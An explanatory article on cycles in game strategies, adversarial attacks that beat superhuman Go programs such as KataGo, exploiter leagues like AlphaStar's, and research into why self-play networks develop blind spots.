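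The study measured cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, with a method called Nash clustering. The method finds the best mixture of players for a captain who must pick one without knowing the rival captain's choice. It puts every player in that mixture into the first cluster, removes them and repeats the process with the rest. If the results form a strict ranking, each cluster contains one player. A cycle at the top puts several players in the first cluster. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both ends.

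Some other games didn't fit this pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player has to choose unpredictably among many arrangements. Kuhn poker seemed to have a similar shape, so hidden information may keep cycles common among strong poker strategies that never vary their play.

### Cycles in human chess

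In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using a collection of more than a billion online games. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy and calculated the average score between each pair of bands. They measured the Nash clusters and counted the loops in which one band beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Both measures were highest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and fell towards either end. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

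The chess result is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of games. Each rating band averages over thousands of people with different styles, so cycles between styles at the same level disappear. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle. These gaps are probably most common at extreme ratings, so the method may explain part of the narrowing. Neighbouring bands are so evenly matched that chance could create some of the cycles in the middle of the rating range. The data also come from human players, who don't reach KataGo's level of skill.

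### Does KataGo fit the picture?

Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. Their attacker, which most amateurs can beat, wins nearly every game against KataGo. They argue that if the claim were true, comparisons involving a program that strong should be mostly transitive.

A defender of the spinning-top hypothesis could reply that the adversary isn't a strong player. The hypothesis allows many cycles among weak strategies, and a cycle that includes two weak players isn't a cycle among the strongest strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training a program to beat a given opponent may produce a strategy that beats that opponent but is very weak overall.

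This reply works only if skill means average results. The simplest version of the hypothesis divides players into layers, with everyone in a higher layer beating everyone in a lower one. A cycle of wins can't cross layers under that definition, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateur must all be in the same layer. Every professional who loses to KataGo and would beat the adversary must be in it too. That layer would then include both amateurs and one of the strongest programs in the world.

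Two members of the cycle can also be superhuman. Leela Zero won about 94% of its games against the adversary, and KataGo is stronger than Leela Zero in ordinary play. With suitable search settings, the adversary should therefore beat KataGo, KataGo should beat Leela Zero, and Leela Zero should beat the adversary.

Because real games don't divide neatly into layers, Czarnecki and colleagues measure clusters instead. Clusters are a looser grouping, since the first one might contain only KataGo, the adversary and a program that beats the adversary. The top would still be narrow, but that wouldn't protect KataGo from a weak specialist.

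A second reply is that the experiments were unlikely to find such a specialist. Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, while the cyclic adversary wins only on boards of 12×12 and above. None of their board-game players had been trained to beat a particular opponent. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies, so a sample of 1,000 could easily miss a rare one. The exception is StarCraft II, where AlphaStar's training population included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in others. Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles began to appear as the exploiters joined.

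The second reply is more convincing, but it limits the hypothesis to players who are trying to play well in general. The experiments support the claim that the stronger of two such players usually wins, though the AlphaGo and Zen results show that there are exceptions. The experiments don't show how a strong player will do against someone who has trained only to beat it.

KataGo's first defence only temporarily broke the triangle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits, but Tseng and colleagues retrained adversaries that beat later networks.

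### Newer rating methods

Researchers are still developing ratings that can represent cycles, and some of these methods aim to predict individual match-ups. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) adds a category to each player's Elo rating. A table records how much better or worse each category does against the others than the ratings predict, and the method updates both the ratings and the categories after every game. It could put the adversary, KataGo and the amateur from the Go triangle in separate categories, and the table would record that the adversary's category counters KataGo's.

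*Deviation Ratings* (2025) introduces a method that aims for a fairer ranking. As with Nash averaging, adding copies of a strategy doesn't change the ratings. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that plays the equilibrium mixture, an ordinary average ranked rock first and the equilibrium option third, while deviation ratings rated all four equally.

The α-Rank method models a population whose members keep switching to strategies that do better against the current ones, and ranks each strategy by how common it is in the long run. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses α-Rank because Elo can't represent the cycles in the game it studies. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) reports α-Rank results alongside Elo scores for the same reason.

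Combining the preferences of several judges can also create a cycle, even when each judge ranks the agents consistently. The same sometimes happens with votes in an election with three candidates. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) tests its method, NashEval, on language models and simulated driving, using preferences from three such judges. For each context, NashEval looks for a mixture of agents that is hard to beat. It identified the agents in that mixture more accurately than a method based on the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo.

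None of these methods would have revealed KataGo's weakness in advance, because they can describe a cycle only once the relevant games are in the data, and there were no such games before the attack. The methods that rank players fairly also lose some predictive power. Rating KataGo and the adversary as equals doesn't help predict who will win when they play each other.

### What a rating predicts

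An Elo rating predicts results within the population of players that produced it, as long as they keep playing roughly as before. KataGo's rating is a good guide to its next game against a professional or an ordinary program, even if the two have never played each other, because both have played many similar opponents.

A rating becomes an unreliable forecast of results when the opponent has prepared for that particular program. Wang and colleagues point out that this can happen even on an ordinary Go server, where people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust their strategies while the bot stays the same. The bot's rating may therefore partly reflect how many of its opponents have learned to beat it.

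The adversary's rating shows how large the error can be. A spectator who knew only its rank of 17 kyu would have given it practically no chance against KataGo, but it won. If they had judged it by that win alone, they would have wrongly expected it to beat every human easily. To forecast either matchup correctly, they would have needed to know how those two players do against each other.

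## Does training against exploiters remove blind spots?

KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, and later defences added attacks to its training one at a time. A program can instead train against a whole population of opponents, including some trained only to find its weaknesses. Another approach keeps self-play but changes the learning rule so that play settles near an equilibrium.

### Why self-play can circle or settle too early

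Self-play teaches a program to beat its current opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always throws rock learns to throw paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time but loses every round to its best response, so these wins don't show that the program has become harder to exploit.

Real training shifts probabilities gradually, but the strategies still circle. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes the standard result that if both players keep moving towards whatever works best at the moment, their strategies orbit the equilibrium and never reach it. The average of all their past strategies does approach it, as in counterfactual regret minimisation, but developers of neural networks usually keep the latest network rather than an average.

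A program trained by self-play can also settle on a style too early. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a program that fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and handles them badly, it loses more games, so training discourages building them long before the program could learn to use them. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, add that an agent that loses whatever it does gets no information about which of its moves were better. The ring attack in Go may be hard to discover for the same reasons, since a copy of KataGo that carried out half of it would lose.

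Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that self-play's convergence guarantees depend on the learner eventually finding a best response, but a real learner may get stuck before then.

### Playing against the whole past

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, stops the circling by training each new strategy against the average of all the earlier ones. The table shows this for rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock. When two shapes do equally well, the player switches to the new one.

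| Round | Best response to the past | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starts with rock) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |

Before round 3, the past throws are half rock and half paper. Against that mixture, paper gains half a point on average and scissors breaks even, so the player throws paper again. The player still cycles through the three shapes, but each cycle takes longer and the overall mix gets closer to a third of each. A player who copies the throw from a randomly chosen past round therefore becomes harder to exploit over time.

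In a large game, every round of this procedure means training a whole new agent, and it may take a great many rounds. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) try to need fewer by choosing more carefully which past strategies to train against:

1. Start with a small population of strategies.
2. Play every strategy against every other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which each side picks one strategy from the population, and find its equilibrium mixture.
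4. Train a new agent to beat an opponent who draws a strategy from that mixture at the start of each game.
5. Add the new agent to the population and go back to step 2. Stop when the new agent can't gain anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with only rock, it adds paper, the best response. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so PSRO adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new agent can gain against it. This is the game's exact solution, which PSRO reaches after adding two strategies.

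This works so well because the best response in rock-paper-scissors is easy to find. In a large game, step 4 uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to wins more likely, and it may miss the best response. The procedure can then stop while the mixture still has a weakness. New agents may also add little to the population. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare several candidates at each step and keep those that leave the population as a whole least exploitable. In their experiments, this took significantly fewer steps than earlier versions of PSRO.

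### AlphaStar's league

The best-known program trained against exploiters is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. Each chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. Some strategies beat one another in a cycle, so naive self-play is poorly suited to the game.

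AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve copies then trained in a league for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips. From time to time the league saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player, and it ended with almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, are the ones DeepMind wanted to keep. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all the past players in the league. The other 15% are against old main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
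- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, play against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of the time also practises against earlier, easier versions.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, play against all past players and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

A main exploiter joins the league as a frozen player once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it runs out of time. It then restarts from the network that imitates people. League exploiters join under a similar rule but restart only a quarter of the time, and main agents never restart. Restarting exploiters gives the league new attacks, and it doesn't matter if the exploiters themselves are easy to beat.

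If main agents chose past opponents at random, they would waste most games on players they always beat, and would rarely meet a rare but dangerous exploiter. The league instead chooses opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

(1 − A's win rate against B)^p

where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead, where x is the win rate, which favours opponents of about their own level. Here is an example with four opponents and p set to 2.

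| A's win rate against the opponent | Random choice | Rule favouring hard opponents | Rule favouring even opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

Under the rule for hard opponents, an agent can't make up for one bad match-up by winning easily elsewhere. The rule shifts training from average-case towards worst-case strength, at least against opponents already in the league.

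### How much the league helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simplified setting, with one map, one race and less training. A league of main agents alone reached an internal Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by self-play alone reached nearly the same rating as those trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but were more likely to lose the ability to beat their earlier versions.

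In the full league, main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Since each exploiter had a limited time to find a weakness, this suggests that weaknesses became harder to find. The main agents also improved against 17 test opponents that followed particular human strategies and had trained without exploiters. The Protoss players formed about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Later main agents consistently beat earlier ones, so the league had largely prevented such cycles among them.

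The final agents played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see at once. They earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. This put them in Grandmaster, the top league, above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar's agents played from anonymous accounts, so their opponents couldn't prepare for them. Vinyals and colleagues stopped an earlier test when people worked out which account was AlphaStar. They say these tests don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play, which is what one would want to know after training it against exploiters.

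An earlier version, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls preliminary, did face the same professionals more than once. It won all ten games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, but had fewer restrictions than the final agents. MaNa then beat a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain how he won, and one loss by an early prototype is weak evidence about whether the final league had a weakness that someone could exploit repeatedly.

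### Letting the public look for weaknesses

A developer can also let thousands of people try to beat a program. OpenAI Five learned to play the team game Dota 2 through self-play. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players, under simplified rules and with only some of the game's characters.

This is a better test for exploits than a few exhibition matches, because somebody may stumble on a weakness. But the percentage doesn't show whether the few who won were lucky or found a trick they could repeat. KataGo would also have passed such a public test for years, since its many users didn't find the ring attack.

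A more recent program faced some of its opponents much more often. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, using plain self-play without a league. It came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

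So a program can be superhuman in a game of this type without training against exploiters. The first of those players had 256 games to find a weakness and still lost about three-quarters of them, which is decent evidence that the agent had no weakness he could easily find and exploit. It is much weaker evidence that a trained adversary couldn't find one.

### How many opponents are enough?

Czempin and Gleave tested population training by training a victim against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then froze the victim and measured how long a new adversary had to train to beat it.

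One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some of these victims were robust and others were easy to beat. Other victims were trained with a population of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Adversaries generally needed more training to beat victims from larger populations, and with 80 opponents they needed almost twice as much as against self-play victims.

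This protection required far more training. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so training against 80 of them took 81 times as many steps in total. The adversary's training roughly doubled, but it fell from nearly 60% of the defender's total to less than 1.5%. Adversaries that kept training also eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, they got worse with further training, perhaps because their training was unstable.

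Training against exploiters worked better in the second game, Simple Push. An attacker and a defender move between two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the real target. Adversaries couldn't exploit the attacker until the researchers added a channel for meaningless messages. The best strategy is to ignore the messages, but a self-play agent can learn to react to them, which lets an adversary confuse it. Training the attacker against two opponents removed most of the weakness, and training against 16 was no better. Adversaries then needed at least as much training as the attacker to gain an advantage.

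Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game has. Simple Push has a handful, while Laser Tag has many. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if they differed more. Dharna and colleagues try to get such variety by having a language model write strategies as computer code and keeping an archive of those that are new or better than the most similar one already in it.

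### Learning that aims at an equilibrium

Regularised learning does not need a large population. The program plays against itself, but training penalises it for moving too far from a reference strategy. This penalty makes play settle instead of cycling between strategies. If the reference stays fixed, however, play settles slightly away from the true equilibrium.

DeepMind's program DeepNash uses a method called R-NaD, which replaces the reference strategy with the current one at regular intervals. Once the program reaches an equilibrium, the two strategies are the same, so the pull toward the reference disappears.

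DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash beat existing programs in nearly every match and ranked third among expert players on Gravon, an online platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), predicts in that paper that DeepNash would do very well at a world championship. Stratego has an estimated 10^535 game states, so nobody can calculate how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium.

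Its successor Ataraxos is much stronger and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which starts with strong regularisation and large learning steps, then moves to weaker regularisation and smaller steps. During a game, Ataraxos estimates where the hidden pieces might be, plays out the possible moves and adjusts its strategy for that one decision.

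The researchers tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, in 20 games over three weeks. They told him that the program wouldn't adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

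A similar program for Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The top-ranked player played two of those series, and so had 100 games to find a weakness.

These series test for exploits much better than an anonymous ladder does. But Niemeijer had to find any weakness himself in 20 games, while Pelrine beat KataGo by copying an adversary that had trained on about a million games. There seem to be no published attempts to train an adversary against Ataraxos, so nobody knows whether it has a weakness comparable to KataGo's vulnerability to the ring.

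### Which method leaves the smallest weakness?

In smaller games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly instead of relying on whichever opponents are available. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on five games: a version of liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have millions of situations for a player to learn, far more than Leduc hold'em. The comparison took about 7,000 training runs.

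None of the methods, including PSRO, R-NaD and a neural version of fictitious play, did better than three simpler self-play algorithms that reward the agent for keeping its choices random. PSRO did poorly in most of the games, although in one it sometimes found a perfect strategy. R-NaD matched the simpler algorithms in a few cases but usually did worse.

The limit of 10 million steps per run may have hurt PSRO, which has to train a complete new agent each time it adds to the population. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, and acknowledge that newer versions might do better. Even so, their results make it hard to argue that a population is necessary for low exploitability. The reward for randomness may have much of the same effect, by stopping self-play from switching entirely to the latest best response.

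Savcı (2026) studied the reference strategy more closely, in small games where exploitability can be calculated exactly and in some larger ones. His own method, which uses a running average of the program's past strategies as the reference, tied with R-NaD when each had its best settings. In the larger games, he tested one common setting for each method by freezing the trained agents and training new opponents to attack them. R-NaD's agents had collapsed into easily exploited play in 10 of 40 runs, while the running-average agents never did. Across all settings, though, the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that a good method can still fail if the reference gets too far out of date.

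Attacking a frozen agent in this way is slowly becoming part of ordinary testing. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers against each program and reports the best one's result. If no attacker matches the program's result against itself, the paper records a failed search and doesn't count the program as safe. Each attacker gets only a tenth as many training steps as the longest-trained program in the comparison, so the result is still a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

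Researchers also find weaknesses in larger games when they search for them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) examined TiZero, a strong program for a football video game. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and, for each one, looks for starting positions where TiZero does much worse than a comparison player. One of the failures it found involved the offside rule. As with the altered Go boards, an opponent would still have to reach these positions during a match.

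### Has anyone tried this in Go?

No published Go program of KataGo's strength appears to have trained in a league or against a population of exploiters. Tseng and colleagues suggested the idea in 2024 after their nine-round arms race. The team of AlphaZero chess players was a population, but its training rewarded them for playing differently from each other, not for finding each other's weaknesses.

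The compute required is probably one reason. AlphaStar's league trained four agents for every main agent it kept, with equal resources for each. At the same ratio, a league for KataGo's May 2024 network would take about 166,000 GPU-days, compared with 41,500 for the network alone. The exploiters might need much less than an equal share, since the published attacks on KataGo used a small fraction of its training compute.

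It's also unclear how much a league would help. AlphaStar's league was designed largely to stop agents from forgetting old opponents, but the victim in the Go arms race lost mainly to new versions of the ring, not to attacks it had forgotten. This makes Go look more like Laser Tag than Simple Push, and a small population of similar attackers would probably miss many variations.

A league might still find blind spots faster by starting exploiters from different points, which is how Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack. AlphaStar's resets serve a similar purpose. Researchers would have to freeze the resulting Go program and let an outside team train new adversaries against it to find out whether this had worked. That team should probably get at least 5,000 GPU-days, about as much new training as the ninth adversary received, since a weaker attack could easily miss a flaw.

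## Do the blind spots come from self-play or from any limited learner?

The cause of Go programs' blind spots determines whether a league, or any other change in training, could remove them. One possible cause is the type of neural network that nearly all these programs used. Another is self-play, which rarely produces the positions the attacks rely on. It may also be that any learner with limited data and computing power ends up with exploitable errors somewhere, and that Go programs are the case people have studied most closely.

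| Suspected cause | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| The type of network | A strong program with a different type of network judges rings correctly |
| Self-play | Networks of every type misjudge rings after self-play, but not after training on wider data or with better feedback |
| Limits of any learner | Systems that never used self-play also have exploitable blind spots, though not always the same ones |

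More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a network might be prone to a certain error, and self-play might fail to correct it.

### A rule that fails when the stones form a ring

The KataGo networks in the published attacks were convolutional. Each layer updates the values at every point on the board by combining them with the values at neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone spreads one step at a time, over many layers.

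In the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained how this could produce the blind spot. He suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it would pass a count of four to its western neighbour. A similar count would travel the other way.

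If a network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, it counts each liberty once when the stones form a line or branch like a tree. In a ring, the total returns to where it started and adds the same liberties again. For example, if a ring of 20 stones has five liberties and each of the network's 60 layers passes the total one stone along, the total could go round three times and reach 15. A group with 15 liberties is rarely in danger, so the program would play elsewhere.

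To count correctly, the network would have to track which points it had already counted. Wu thinks this takes up more of the network and is harder to learn, and there is little reason to learn it. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple rule almost always works. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

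The explainer's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. In his tests, KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared when he edited the position so that the surrounding stones no longer linked up, even though the group inside was still surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inside group made no difference. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which all use convolutional networks, also badly misjudged rings when he tried them by hand.

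This is good evidence that the ring matters, but weaker evidence for double counting in particular. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm, so any miscount must arise in something the network computes itself. Nobody has found the faulty rule inside the network. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad outline of his account, the combination of convolution and scarce data. He said he had no idea whether another type of network would do better.

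### Networks that see the whole board at once

Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it by self-play, using a method similar to KataGo's. According to *Vision transformer* on the team's website, its estimated rating at 32,768 visits was 3,877, about level with the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

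The transformer also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11×11. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After the researchers retrained the adversary against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

In one of the adversary's wins, the transformer completed a ring in the centre at move 248 and captured the stones inside it at move 255. That capture would normally have saved the ring, but the adversary played back into the empty space and built a new group there. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

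Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. The weakness can occur without convolution, but convolution could still make it worse. Their transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of what KataGo's June 2022 network received, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly. A transformer may learn the same faulty rule as a convolutional network because the rule works in nearly every training game.

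*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with ResTNet, a hybrid that replaces three of the ten with transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. The researchers then had each network play 30 games from each of 24 positions in which the cyclic adversary had already built a ring. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of the games against the convolutional network and 24% of those against the hybrid.

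The two networks had the same training data, so the difference must come from their design. However, the adversary had not trained against either of them. KataGo's defended networks also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones, so a determined attacker would probably win more than 24% of the time.

Ju and colleagues found a similar difference with ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the stones zigzag across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small extra output to predict the ladder's result from what each network had already computed. The predictions were right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid, where guessing would give about 50%. Ladders are common, and the researchers collected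 more than 1.6 million examples from human games, so the convolutional network's trouble with them is better explained by the difficulty of passing information across the board than by scarce data. KataGo avoids the problem because its programmers gave it a separate ladder-reading routine.

More transformer blocks aren't always better, though. On 9×9 boards, which were small enough for Ju and colleagues to train by self-play, a network made only of transformer blocks won 40% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while the purely convolutional network won 55% and the best hybrid won 61%. So a pure transformer like the one Tseng and colleagues used may not be the fairest test of what a different design can do.

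### What self-play fails to teach

Convolution is not the only cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits has little incentive to explore. If it misjudges rings, its opponent does too, so neither exploits the other's mistake.

Their transformer shared another weakness with earlier Go programs. In the game it lost to a professional, it fell behind in the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated corner opening. KataGo's developers had fixed this weakness by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer's training didn't include. The professional agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the transformer won. Two very different networks had trouble with the same opening after similar training, which suggests that the training caused the weakness.

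Smaller games allow a more direct test, because researchers can give a program the right answers and see whether it can learn them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) did this with Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player removes a square and every square below it, to its right, or both. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. A solver can work out which positions are winning for the player to move, and a move is correct if it leaves the opponent in a losing position.

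On a 10-by-11 board, plain AlphaZero found a winning move on only 47% of the turns where one existed, and its first move was a mistake in all 60 test games.

Kong and colleagues then changed what the network learned from. To AlphaZero's usual training penalties for errors by the policy head and the value head, they added a third:

total penalty = policy penalty + value penalty + λ × solver penalty

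The solver penalty is large when the policy head gives a low probability to the moves the solver recommends, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The network, the search and the self-play procedure stayed the same. The table shows how often each version played a correct move, both in complete games and in positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Plain, full games | With solver, full games | Plain, random positions | With solver, random positions |
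|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 40% | 83% |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 59% | 77% |

The 10×11 result shows that the convolutional network was capable of playing a whole game perfectly but hadn't learned to do so through self-play. Neither the network's design nor its size can explain plain AlphaZero's failure there. In Connect Four, the solver helped much less, so either that network had other limits or the extra penalty wasn't enough.

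Plain AlphaZero played correctly in the researchers' test games on square Chomp boards, possibly because square boards have an easy solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards in general.

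A second problem appeared in the random positions, where the version that played perfect full games on the 10×11 board still chose a losing move in 6 of 35. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play never reaches such positions, so the network had little practice with them. If so, a program trained only on positions from its own play can have gaps even when its feedback is perfect, and an opponent could in principle steer the game toward them.

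Self-play can also give the wrong feedback. In Connect Four, players in a lost position went on to win 14% of the time because the opponent made a mistake, and the value head then learned to rate those positions as wins. But the rate of such wins was 17% in the version with the solver's help, so wrong feedback alone can't explain why that version played better.

### Nim, and how far small games carry over

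Zhou and Riis found similar trouble with Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022). In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Each heap can be written as a sum of different powers of two. If every power appears an even number of times across the heaps, the player to move is losing, so the right move is one that leaves the opponent in such a position.

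Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 split into powers of two as 2 + 1, 4, and 4 + 1, so 4 and 1 each appear twice and 2 appears once. The winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, where each power of two appears an even number of times.

Neural networks are notoriously bad at learning to tell whether a count is odd or even. Changing one object can reverse the answer, so a network that uses most of the position may still do no better than chance. Zhou and Riis found that adjusting the training settings of an AlphaZero-style program made little difference. They also tested whether the problem came from reinforcement learning or only from the difficulty of learning odd and even counts. They concluded that reinforcement learning has deeper problems with such games because the difficulties compound. Presumably, a value head that does no better than chance can't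 guide the search, and the policy head then learns to imitate the search's bad moves.

Riis later suggested showing the network several recent positions instead of one. Kong and colleagues found that this didn't help in Chomp and made play worse on the 9×10 board.

We should be careful about applying these results to Go. Kong and colleagues say their results may not hold beyond the two games they studied, and that they haven't isolated the cause of the failures. In Chomp and Nim, a single wrong move loses to a perfect opponent, while a Go player who is well ahead can make many mistakes and still win. Neither study tested whether a weak player could exploit the errors.

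Self-play can fail to teach a program something that its network could represent, and this finding probably does carry over. KataGo's history supports it. Once its developers added ring positions to its training, its judgement of many of them changed dramatically within two months, according to Wu, though the network was still convolutional.

### Why perfect play is out of reach, and why that isn't the explanation

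There is also a mathematical reason to expect errors from any fast program. In the early 1980s, mathematicians proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete for chess and Go on boards of any size. (The proofs leave out chess's fifty-move rule and use a simple version of Go's ko rule.) These problems are therefore among the hardest solvable in exponential time, where the work can multiply with each increase in board size. No method can solve them for every board in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the board's size, so any program that runs in polynomial time must misjudge some positions on some boards.

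The theorem describes what happens as boards keep growing, but a 19×19 board has a fixed size, so the theorem doesn't show that exploits like the cyclic attack are inevitable. A large enough table could list the right move for every position on a board that size. Nobody could build such a table, but the theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller program that plays perfectly at that size.

The theorem also covers every position, including contrived ones that might never come up in a real game. A player who starts from the empty board needs to handle only the positions that an opponent can force. This can be much easier. In square Chomp, for example, the copying strategy wins from the start on a square of any size, even if the player using it can't judge most other positions. An attacker also has limited computing power, so it can't exploit an error that would take longer than a lifetime to find.

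More importantly, judging whether a ring is in danger is well within what computers can work out, even though KataGo gets it wrong. An amateur can often tell by counting the ring's liberties, and a short hand-written program could do the counting.

### Learners that never played themselves

A more modest version of this explanation is that a system learning from a limited number of examples may settle on a rule that fits nearly all of them but fails elsewhere. If this causes the blind spots, systems trained without self-play should have similar ones.

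Image classifiers are the best-known case. They learn from labelled pictures rather than self-play, yet attackers can make them fail badly with specially prepared inputs. Tseng and colleagues note that transformers have generally been modestly more robust than convolutional networks here too, although some studies dispute this.

Chess provides an example closer to Go. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models on lists of chess moves. The games came from people, chess engines or players who chose legal moves at random, never from the models themselves. The researchers then tested whether an opponent making only legal moves could get a model to reply with an illegal one. Their strongest attacker looked one move ahead and picked the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

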